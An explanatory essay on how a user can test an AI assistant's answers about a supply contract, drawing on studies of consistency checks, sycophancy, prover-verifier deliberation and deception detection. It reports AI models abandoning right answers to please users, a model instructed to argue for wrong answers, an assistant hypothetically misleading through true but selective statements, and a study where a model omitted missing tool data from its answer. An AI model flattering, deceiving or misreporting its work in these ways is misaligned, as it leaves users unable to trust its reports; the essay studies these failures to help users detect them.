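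In one example from Villa and colleagues, one guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction, another is handing out flyers, and the question is which of them is giving. The model's explanation was that the first guest was donating items and was therefore giving, but its final choice was the second guest. The system generated a question about whether donating items implies that the guest is giving items, with "yes" as the expected answer, and another, "Is donating items giving?", with "no" as the expected answer. A reader would notice at once that the explanation contradicts the final choice, but Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect this kind of inconsistency.

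Villa and colleagues tested the quality of the questions on 20 explanations from one model, with three people rating each question. To get full marks, a question had to be coherent, answerable with yes or no, able to reveal a contradiction, and paired with the right expected answer. In the best version of the system, 18 of 40 attempts received full marks from at least two raters, while 12 produced nothing usable. When the researchers instead asked a language model to write the follow-ups, the best version of this approach earned full marks on 23 of 60 attempts. The difference could easily be chance. Most of the language model's other questions were good English but could not have revealed a contradiction.

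The experiment did not measure how many errors the questions exposed, but it suggests that many natural-sounding follow-ups cannot expose any. A user can guard against this by writing down the expected answer before asking. If the owner can't say which reply would contradict the summary, she is asking a clarifying question. Asking the system for more questions at once did not help, as the share with full marks fell from 37.5% with one question per explanation to 21.7% with three.

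### The same conversation or a new one

In *LM vs LM*, the examinee's earlier answers stay in the conversation while it answers new questions. Most users question a chatbot the same way, which makes contradictions less likely. The model generates each answer as a continuation of the conversation, so once it has said that leaving the contract is free, it is more likely to agree with that than to contradict it. If the first answer is wrong, later ones are therefore more likely to be wrong in a way that supports it.

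In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions on prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, chosen so that a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, though that product is 9,685. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false supporting claims as false when asked in a new session, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

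These models usually answered "yes" or "no" before giving reasons. Telling them to think step by step made them far more accurate, so current systems that reason before answering should make fewer of these mistakes. But when the models still got the answer wrong, their reasoning nearly always contained such claims. Zhang, Press and colleagues did not ask the same checking questions in the original conversation, so the 67% and 87% figures do not measure how much starting a new session helped.

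A more recent preprint by Chakrabarti (2026), *Reliability Scales Inversely*, finds a similar pattern within long answers. In responses that mixed true and false claims, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one in the smallest Qwen3 model tested, and 1.71 times as likely in an 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models made fewer false claims, but each was more likely to lead to another. Later false claims in a run were also harder to detect by sampling, because the model's alternative answers varied less than they did at the first false claim. A user with time to question only part of a long answer may therefore do better to look for its first false claim.

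Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answer from the model's input, so a false statement in that answer can't influence the next one. It does not change what the model learned in training or how it processes a document, so it helps detect guesses but not errors the model makes consistently.

The owner also has to avoid repeating the error in her own questions. Asking "Why is there no fee for leaving?" would bring the false claim into the new conversation, so she can instead ask "What does it cost to leave in the second year?" Developers face the same choice when they automate the process. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model drafts an answer, plans questions to check it, answers them, and then revises the draft. The paper compares versions that differ in how separately the model handles the checking questions.

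### Rephrased and indirect questions

Rewording a question is another way to get a second answer. The examiners in *LM vs LM* did this in about 60% of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read, and *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to ask itself factual questions again in different words and judge whether its answers agree. Rewording can also change right answers, so a user who rejects every answer that changes will reject some good ones. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that varying the prompt produced inconsistency of over 50% on some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT. They conclude that common detection methods measure consistency and not correctness.

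An indirect question asks for a detail that the system should know if its claim is true. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested this on invented books and articles. They asked six models for 1,000 titles each on computer science topics, and a web search found no match for 47% of GPT-4's titles and 60% of ChatGPT's. To catch the invented titles, they asked the model directly whether each work existed, ten times, and counted how often it said yes. They also asked it indirectly, in three independent sessions, who wrote the work, and had the same model estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for open-ended descriptions.

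Suppose the owner asks the assistant whether exit fees like hers are common, and it cites an article called "Exit Fees in Long-Term Supply Contracts". She asks whether the article exists, and the assistant says it does. She learns little from this, because "yes" is an easy answer to repeat. She opens three new conversations and asks in each who wrote the article. The replies are Hartley and Okafor, then Lindqvist, then Moss and Hartley. An article has only one list of authors, so at least two of the replies are wrong, and she has good reason to doubt that the article exists.

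The test can miss an invented title or flag a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors, Hillier and Lieberman, in all three sessions. They did write a book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title was close enough to produce a consistent false answer. A model may also reproduce a real title but not the authors' names, and then its guesses will differ even though the work exists. Answers about the year or journal are harder to interpret because the same paper can appear in several places in different years.

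Agrawal and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well each method separated real titles from invented ones. The AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen invented title as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect question did better than any of the direct ones. For GPT-4, the indirect question scored 0.878 and the best direct one scored 0.887, which is not a clear difference. Combining direct and indirect questions gave the best result for every model. Searching for the exact title would have been more reliable than any of these methods, so it is the better first step for users who can do it.

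### Errors that never contradict themselves

All of these methods depend on the wrong answer changing. Self-consistent errors stay the same, and Tan and colleagues found that they are no rarer in larger models.

They also tested four types of error detector on two sets of questions, one in which every wrong answer was an inconsistent error and one in which every wrong answer was self-consistent. The table gives the range of AUROC scores over four models and two datasets. The probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on.

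| Detector | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the model found its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | The model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
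| Cross-model probe | Internal activity of two models | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy is the closest of these to asking the same question several times in fresh conversations. Among the methods that needed no training, it was the best at detecting inconsistent errors. On self-consistent errors it did no better than guessing, and sometimes scored below 0.5, which means it tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. This almost follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for not varying, whereas some right answers vary a little. More surprisingly, the other three detectors also lost accuracy, although they do not rely on repeated answers. Even a model's internal activity distinguishes self-consistent errors from correct answers less well than it does inconsistent ones.

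The cross-model probe also uses a second model. This model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe is trained on its internal activity. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This works because different models tend to make different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In one comparison, where a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter one, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's own probe.

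An ordinary user can't see a system's internal activity, but she can ask another developer's system the same question without showing it the first answer. If the 9.6% is typical, this would expose many errors that the first system would keep repeating. But that figure comes from one pair of models answering short factual questions, and two assistants reading the same badly drafted schedule may well make the same mistake.

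### Whether the method still works on newer models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes the problem worse. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on more than 22,000 factual questions, before and after this training. The trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers to which they assigned a probability of at least 95%. When Huang and colleagues sampled each of these confident errors ten more times, 68.4% produced the same false name. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in the original models to 0.51 in the assistants. The lower figure may mainly reflect the confident errors, because Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy still worked well on inconsistent errors in assistants of similar size.

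Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies that a developer could apply without retraining, including asking the model to correct itself and comparing repeated samples. No remedy removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while preserving at least 97% of the right answers.

*BEACON* (2026) reports similarly weak results for consistency checks on its own benchmark. Semantic entropy scored 0.595 and other comparisons of repeated answers reached 0.579, while a detector that combined 31 signals scored up to 0.825. The developers of the winning method made this comparison, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Huang and colleagues also used models much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, and how often those systems repeat their errors is still unknown. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers match more often, which gives some reason to expect that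 the problem persists in those systems.

### What agreement and contradiction are worth

The owner can estimate what agreement is worth in the same way as a reassuring reply. Suppose that 80% of the assistant's answers are right, and that she gets the same answer in ten fresh conversations. Suppose also that right answers always repeat and that wrong ones repeat 68.4% of the time, as the confident errors did in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The probability that the answer is right is then

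0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.684) ≈ 85%.

If only 5% of wrong answers repeated, a repeated answer would have about a 99% chance of being correct. Agreement is therefore strong evidence against a random guess but weak evidence against a stable false belief. A system that is misrepresenting the contract may also give consistent answers on purpose. Researchers have tried other methods for detecting this, such as a fixed set of unrelated questions or questioning by an opponent.

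A contradiction needs no such estimate. If two statements cannot both be true, at least one is false, whatever the model and however it was trained. But the false one may not be the original answer. In 45% of the examinations Cohen and colleagues read in which the examiner had rejected a right claim, the examinee had given a wrong answer to one of the questions. Suppose that rewording a question changes 10% of the assistant's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. When an answer changes, the probability that the original was wrong is

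(0.20 × 0.32) / (0.20 × 0.32 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 44%.

This is more than double the 20% the owner started with, but the original answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Asking the assistant which of its two answers is correct would only produce a third answer. If she has time to read only one schedule, she should read the one the assistant has contradicted itself about.

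## Challenging an answer and seeing whether it survives

Usually the owner has only a vague doubt about a single answer, not a contradiction to point to, so she asks, "Are you sure?" The question gives the assistant no new information about the contract. If the assistant then says there is a fee after all, it may have found its mistake, or it may only be giving way to her.

### How often models give up right answers

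Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy, and they trace it partly to training that rewards the answers people prefer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that when Laban and colleagues challenged models with "are you sure?" in a 2023 test, the models reversed about 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

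Newer measurements differ widely between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without any argument flipped 38.6% of eligible answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% from Mistral-7B and 0.8% from Gemma-2-9B. All three are small, older models.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, also counted how often pushback corrected a wrong answer. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models trivia questions, then expressed doubt, cited an expert, showed disappointment or appealed to what other people think. In their earlier study, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two very small models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under such pressure and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. The new results contradicted the researchers' prediction that pushback would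 do more harm than good at every model size. The rate of abandoning right answers was 5 times the rate of correcting wrong ones in the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, but 0.7 times in the largest, with 14 billion.

These outcomes also depend partly on the precision of the model's arithmetic. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran models with less precise arithmetic, about one outcome in ten changed. The owner can therefore infer little from a single reversal.

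*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest measurements for current commercial systems. Huang and Zhang gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge, because a model sometimes changes its answer when simply asked again. A mild challenge that named no alternative increased how often the model changed its answer by 21.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.0 for the newer Claude Sonnet 5. It had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

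Stating an opposing opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the mild challenge, but moved Sonnet 4.6 by only 2.9. Across the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. An assistant that withstands "Are you sure?" may therefore give way when the owner says "I think there is a fee", or the reverse. The models were making moral judgments without an answer key, so the figures measure how easily they move, not how often they end up wrong. Nine of the eleven models also did little or no reasoning before answering, which may have made them easier to move.

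Sycophancy in a broader sense is still common in the newest models. *FIGS* (2026) tested for it in longer conversations, and its counts imply that GPT-6 Astra failed 27% of the samples and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64%. A prompt emphasizing facts lowered these rates to 3% and 7%. With that prompt, however, Gemini failed 41.8% of the samples in which some validation of the user was appropriate, up from 5.5%.

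### What a changed answer means

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, argues that earlier studies made pushback look worse than it is because they gave models too little room to reply. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The user always objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply using a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing its final answer.

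| Model and test | Longest reply (tokens) | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

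The Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes when they had room to work through the question again, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Aamir and Bin Adil asked for concise answers and capped replies at 150 tokens, so their figures may understate how often models correct themselves.

Whether a challenge improves accuracy overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

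(1 − a)c − ak.

The challenge therefore helps only if the initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). For OLMo on ARC-Challenge, this limit is 74.2%, slightly below the model's initial accuracy of 76.6%. Challenging it therefore lowered accuracy, though the loss is small enough to be chance. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the limit is 76%. If the owner's assistant is right 80% of the time and responds to challenges as Qwen3-4B did, and she always adopts its final answer, challenging it lowers her accuracy from 80% to about 78%.

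A user does better to treat a changed answer as a warning. When Qwen3-4B could reply at length to challenges on 1,000 questions, it abandoned about 90 right answers and corrected about 147 wrong ones. The original answer was therefore wrong at least 62% of the time when the model changed it, compared with 34% across all questions. Answers it kept were right at least 75% of the time, compared with 66% of all original answers. With short replies, the two figures were only 43% and 67%, so an answer that survived a challenge was hardly more trustworthy than before.

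The tone of a reply does not reliably show whether the model has abandoned its answer. OLMo opened 80% of its replies on MMLU with a concession such as an apology, but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. Models can also abandon right answers that they were initially confident in. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

Making a model less likely to change its answers is not a solution. Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B so that it never abandoned a right answer, but it then corrected only 1.5% of its wrong answers, down from 13.8%, and its accuracy stayed the same. The model had to answer without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to longer replies.

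For problems that have a right answer, Huang and Zhang found a more useful sign, which is whether the model writes out its calculations when challenged. Six models tracked two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and then judged whether one had passed a threshold. Without pressure, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six kinds of politely worded pressure, it did so in 70% to 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often reversed itself without any written calculation. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, Haiku abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

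If the assistant changes its answer, the owner should therefore look for new work that she can follow, such as a reference to the schedule that contains the fee. The assistant saying it has checked again is not enough. In one of Huang and Zhang's transcripts, Haiku had the right answer, but when pressed it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation and gave a wrong value.

### Why an explanation does not settle the question

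The owner can ask why leaving is free instead of asking whether the assistant is sure. The assistant might cite the notice clause and explain how the sixty days work. That explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, even if it sounds as though it does. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, which describes the process that produced the answer. They cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's step-by-step reasoning can omit factors that biased its answer. An assistant that follows the supplier's instructions could explain the notice clause at length without mentioning them.

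A written argument can also make a model less likely to abandon an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers to 21 of the counter problems with texts they had written, then challenged them. When the text gave a right answer with a complete derivation, the challenges raised the rate at which Sonnet abandoned it by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text gave just the final value and verdict. A derivation with an error planted in one round also reduced the effect of two challenges to the wrong answer, by 29 and 41 points. The content of the argument still mattered, since Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies to those challenges but abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. On new problems, however, it was no longer clear that a sound derivation made Sonnet less likely to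 abandon a right answer.

Asking for an explanation is still useful because the owner can check its separate steps. She can test the claim that no schedule changes the notice clause without knowing how the assistant arrived at "no fee".

### Challenging one step at a time

*Trust but Verify* turns the demand for an explanation into a procedure called Prover–Verifier Deliberation, inspired by the interactive proofs discussed earlier. One language model, the prover, defends its answer to a multiple-choice question. A second model, the verifier, examines the answer and decides whether to accept it.

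1. The prover chooses an answer, explains it in one sentence, and breaks its argument into three to five sub-claims that someone could check separately, with a short account of the reasoning.
2. The verifier reads this and accepts, rejects or challenges the answer. A challenge has to target the single sub-claim that seems weakest.
3. The prover defends that sub-claim and may change its answer. The verifier then chooses again among the same three verdicts.
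4. If the verifier has not accepted or rejected the answer after a fixed number of turns, usually twelve, the answer counts as rejected.

An answer counts as reliable if it is "accepted with no change", meaning that the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it. If the prover changes its answer and the verifier accepts the new one, the result does not count as reliable, because the change suggests that the prover was uncertain.

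One example asks how to design a quick test for a retrovirus, which stores its genes as RNA. The prover chooses the option of copying the RNA into DNA for sequencing and then developing a real-time PCR kit. One of its supporting claims is that sequencing requires this copying. The verifier objects that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. The prover concedes this but argues that copying is still the standard, validated method in clinical practice, and the verifier accepts. The exchange counts as accepted with no change because "no change" refers only to the final answer, which was right and stayed the same, even though the verifier had shown a supporting claim to be false as stated.

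The verifier also has no answer key and does not look anything up. Its challenges have no guaranteed minimum chance of exposing a false answer, so they are not evidence checks, and the theorems about the conference schedule do not apply. The verifier may accept an answer without challenging it at all. In another version, one model played both roles in a single reply and always accepted its own answer unless the instructions made it start with a challenge.

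The owner can use the same method and also check a claim against the contract, which Haiku could not do in these experiments. She asks the assistant to split "leaving costs nothing" into sub-claims and picks the one that seems least supported, perhaps that no schedule overrides the notice clause. She then asks which pages the assistant relied on and reads them herself.

### What acceptance was worth

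Zhang and colleagues report results for three pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They split the results by whether the prover's first answer was right.

| Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 93.5% | 51.1% |
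| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 83 of 153 (54.2%) | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 109 of 190 (57.4%) | 97.3% | 90.7% |

With Sonnet and Haiku, the verifier was about 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. With the GPT pair, it was about 12 times as likely. If the owner had a verifier this good for her contract, acceptance would raise her confidence from 80% to about 95% with the first pair and 98% with the second.

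However, the verifiers also failed to accept many right answers, a third of them for Haiku and nearly half for GPT-5.4-mini. This is tolerable for someone with time to research the refused answers, but a serious loss for someone who discards them.

Accuracy among accepted answers can mislead when almost all the first answers are right, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's were. In the Gemini pair, 97.3% of the answers that Flash-Lite accepted were right, similar to the GPT pair's result, but so were 90.7% of the answers it did not accept. Only eight first answers were wrong, too few to establish whether Flash-Lite's acceptance was much evidence that an answer was right.

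### Two different results for Sonnet and Haiku

The abstract and main results of *Trust but Verify*, published in May 2026, report a less favourable run with Sonnet and Haiku, in which the verifier accepted 77% of the answers and 84.2% of those were right. In another run, reported in an appendix, the verifier accepted 54.5% of the answers and 93.5% of those were right. The September paper by Zhang and colleagues evidently reports the appendix run, since its percentages, gap and confidence interval are the same. Neither paper explains why the two runs differ.

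The main run's percentages correspond to 152 accepted answers, of which 24 were wrong, compared with 7 of 108 in the appendix run. Counting final answers, Haiku accepted 84% of the right ones and 52% of the wrong ones in the main run. At those rates, its acceptance would raise the owner's confidence from 80% to only about 87%. Until someone repeats the experiment several times, it is safer to assume that the value of Haiku's acceptance could be anywhere between these two results.

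### Challenging compared with asking eight times

Instead of challenging an answer, a user could spend the same effort asking the question repeatedly in fresh conversations and accept the answer only if it never changes. *Trust but Verify* compares the methods on the same 198 questions, all answered by Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Model calls per question | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
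|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples, all agreeing | 8 | 72% | 91.5% |
| Deliberation with Haiku (main run) | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% |
| Deliberation, Haiku told to challenge by default | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% |
| Sonnet in both roles | 1 | 63% | 83.9% |

*Trust but Verify* concludes that deliberation is about as well calibrated as eight samples at a fraction of the cost. The standard version does cost less, since it needs fewer than half as many calls and some of them go to a cheaper model. But 16% of the answers it accepted were wrong, nearly twice the rate for eight samples. The stricter version comes closer, but repeated sampling still accepted more answers and a larger share of them were right, though it used about two more calls. The appendix run can't settle the comparison because the sampling result beside it came from a version of Sonnet with extended reasoning.

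Challenging an answer may be more useful when combined with repeated sampling. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples on 12 questions, and the stricter verifier did not accept 8 of those answers. A challenge can therefore catch some errors that asking again in fresh conversations would miss. However, the verifier also did not accept 27 right answers that the samples agreed on. It accepted 13 wrong answers, and the samples disagreed on 9 of them. When both methods approved an answer, it was right 96.3% of the time, but this happened on only 54% of the questions.

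Repeating the challenge until an answer passes is much less sensible, because each new attempt gives a false answer another chance to be accepted. One version in the appendix let the prover try again after a rejection. It accepted 158 answers, 18 of which were wrong.

### When the questioner is out of its depth

*Trust but Verify* suggests that a verifier can find a broken step in an argument without knowing the answer, but needs its own knowledge to catch a false fact stated with confidence. As evidence, it cites chemistry questions, where long derivations are common and every answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted was right. But GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 15 of the 93 chemistry answers, and 42 of the 78 it did not accept were also right, so the accepted answers may all have been right simply because the model was strict.

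Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert-level questions, shows the need for knowledge more clearly. Sonnet and Haiku went through 513 of its multiple-choice questions, and Sonnet's first answer was right on 96. Haiku accepted 24 of the right answers (25.0%) and 134 of the 417 wrong ones (32.1%). Only 15.2% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 20.1% of all Sonnet's answers. Haiku's acceptance was therefore no reason to trust an answer, and perhaps a slight reason to doubt it.

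The reversal could be chance, because the confidence interval for the gap between accepted and other answers just includes zero. A sensible user would therefore ignore Haiku's verdicts on such questions rather than reverse them. *Trust but Verify* proposes that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognized and accepted those it could not assess at all. Zhang and colleagues call this only a possible explanation, and nobody has yet examined which claims Haiku challenged and why. But people can easily make this kind of mistake. The owner may question the assistant closely about payment dates, which she understands, and accept a paragraph about indemnities because she can't think of anything to ask.

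A stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better. The verifier accepted 158 of 215 right answers (73.5%) and 110 of 298 wrong ones (36.9%). Acceptance was clearly informative, but 41% of the accepted answers were still wrong because so many were wrong at the start. The May paper also reports a small positive gap for Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6, but Zhang and colleagues note that one can't tell from that pair's records whether the prover changed its answer, so this figure has no clear basis.

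The user can't reliably tell from the conversation alone that this has happened. Working out the gap requires knowing the right answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out, although *Trust but Verify* describes the collapse as a signal that doesn't require this knowledge. The share of answers a model accepts is no substitute for the gap. Haiku accepted 31% of the answers on Humanity's Last Exam, which might look like healthy caution, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 43% on GPQA Diamond, and the answers it accepted were almost always right.

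A user can find out whether her challenges expose errors only by testing them on answers she can verify. The owner could take an old contract that a lawyer has already reviewed, ask the assistant about it, and count how many right and wrong answers survive her challenges. If wrong answers survive as often as right ones, her challenges give her no reason to trust an answer about the new contract.

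### A prover told to defend the wrong answer

In all these runs, the prover defended the answer it had chosen itself. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku 4.5, which was not told about this instruction, questioned it as before and accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In a second version, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

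Both rates are lower than the 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted in the ordinary run, but this does not show that deliberate falsehoods are easier to detect in general. Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions it found hard, and many of these were probably hard for Haiku too. The deliberate falsehoods covered all 198 questions, including easy ones to which Haiku may have known the answer. Haiku also rejected a third of the right answers in the ordinary run, so some of its rejections reflect strictness rather than an ability to recognize deception.

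Sonnet was given the correct answer at the start but never switched to it in these runs, even though Haiku had up to twelve rounds to challenge it. Sonnet also had no practice at deceiving Haiku. It worked from a short instruction, and had neither been trained against Haiku nor had a chance to learn which arguments Haiku tends to accept.

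## Questioning a system that misrepresents what it knows

When Sonnet defended wrong answers on instruction, Haiku at least had a false claim to attack. The supplier's assistant can mislead the owner without making one. Suppose it has the whole contract, including the schedule with the fee, and gives her this summary:

- Either side may end the contract on sixty days' notice.
- The notice clause sets no charge for leaving.
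- The customer does not have to give a reason.

All three sentences are true, but together they suggest that leaving is free. The owner could check each one against the contract and find no mistake. Her follow-up questions may not help either. If she asks, the assistant can truthfully say that she can leave in the second year and that the notice clause contains no charge she has overlooked. She won't find a contradiction, because the assistant has said nothing false.

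She needs a question that the assistant can't answer truthfully without revealing the fee, such as "Under the whole contract, including the schedules, what would I pay in total if I left in the second year?" The assistant then has to name the fee, lie or avoid the question. A lie gives her a specific claim to check, and an evasive reply is a warning. But she will only ask this if she already suspects that other terms besides the notice clause apply. Automated lie detectors are limited in the same way. Anthropic points out in its work on them that they score only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

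### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that withholding bad news from a buyer should fail. Their argument assumes that the buyer knows the seller has the information, can verify whatever the seller discloses, and treats silence as a bad sign.

Suppose the owner knows that contracts like hers carry an exit fee of £0, £6,000 or £12,000, all equally common. The assistant can show her the page with the fee or say nothing about it, but it cannot forge a page. The supplier wants her to expect as low a fee as possible.

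1. If no supplier showed the page, she would expect the average fee, £6,000. A supplier with no fee would therefore do better to show it.
2. Once those suppliers show the page, silence means a fee of £6,000 or £12,000, so she expects £9,000. A supplier with a £6,000 fee now does better to show the page too.
3. Only suppliers with a £12,000 fee are still silent, so silence tells her that the fee is £12,000.

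Hiding the highest fee gains the supplier nothing. The owner doesn't need to ask clever questions if she is willing to assume the worst and act on it.

The argument weakens if she is unsure what the assistant has. Suppose that in half of all cases the supplier never gave it the schedule. Take 600 contracts, 100 for each combination of fee and access. The assistant is silent in the 300 cases where it has nothing to show and in the 100 where it is hiding a £12,000 fee. The average fee across these 400 contracts is

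(300 × £6,000 + 100 × £12,000) / 400 = £7,500.

A supplier with a £6,000 fee still shows the page, but one with a £12,000 fee can now stay silent and be mistaken for one that really doesn't know. The owner then underestimates the fee by £4,500. Leaving details out for honest brevity has a similar effect, because the owner then has another innocent explanation for silence. If she uploaded the contract herself, she is better placed than a customer asking about the supplier's internal records, because she knows roughly what information the assistant has.

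The argument fails if she can't verify a disclosure, because every supplier's assistant would then say there is no fee, and she would again expect £6,000.

The user may also fail to notice what the assistant leaves out. A ninety-page contract covers hundreds of matters, a short summary omits most of them, and she cannot assume the worst about each omission. A follow-up question helps most here because it turns an omission she would have missed into a refusal or a false statement. "Is there anything else I should know?" lets the assistant choose something harmless. "List every payment I could owe, with the page for each, and confirm that there are no others" gives her pages to check and a claim of completeness that one missing payment would disprove.

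### Asking about something the user already knows

The owner can also use a fact she has found herself. Suppose she has seen the fee in the schedule. Without mentioning it, she asks the assistant what leaving would cost.

Police interviewers use a similar method called "strategic use of evidence". They ask a suspect to describe events in their own words, then ask about matters the evidence bears on, and only then reveal it. The idea is that a guilty suspect who doesn't know what evidence the police have will tend to avoid or deny incriminating facts, and so contradict the evidence, while an innocent suspect has less reason to do so.

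The owner learns nothing new about the fee this way, but she does learn something about the assistant, and so about the pages she has not read. Suppose she starts with a 20% suspicion that it is misleading her. Say a misleading assistant would leave out the fee 60% of the time and an honest one would miss it 10% of the time. If the reply leaves it out, the probability that the assistant is misleading her becomes

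(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 60%.

If the reply mentions the fee, her suspicion falls to 10%. If she had begun with "I see there is an exit fee in the schedule", either kind of assistant would probably have confirmed it, and she would have learned almost nothing. The percentages are invented, but the comparison does not depend on them. Even if the omission was an honest mistake, she now knows that the assistant misses things that matter to her.

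The method relies on the same secrecy as random checks. Results from police interviews may not carry over to language models, because a suspect has to remember a false story under pressure, while a model can refer back to the whole conversation. But unless the assistant keeps a memory between conversations, the owner can start a new one and try a different question, which a detective can't do with a suspect.

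### Asking what was left out

Rocchia (2026) shows how much can depend on the wording of a request in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*. Rocchia gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 artificial logs of an AI agent looking up data. In each log, a narrow query had returned results, but a broader one had received no response. The log ended with a user's question that only the broader query could answer.

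In 73 of its 100 answers, the model used the old results and did not mention the missing data. Adding "Be honest in your response." reduced that number to 9. However, 83 answers now mentioned the missing data but still relied on the old results, and at most 8 told the user that the question could not yet be answered. Another model, Claude Opus, sorted the answers into these categories, and Rocchia disagreed with several of its classifications in the last category.

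When Rocchia instead asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs in the check. This suggests that the information was available to the model, but Rocchia describes the check only for logs with missing data, so a model that always answered yes would have given the same result.

A general invitation to report problems worked much less well than the direct question. Rocchia asked the model to add a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In two runs, the model wrote that nothing was unresolved in 71 and 70 of the 100 records. In the second run, 70 answers didn't mention the missing data, and none of the accompanying records did either. The direct question was more specific than the form, and the model answered it separately, without having just written a misleading answer. The experiment doesn't show which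 of these differences mattered. It covered one model and one scenario, and Rocchia had developed the form being tested.

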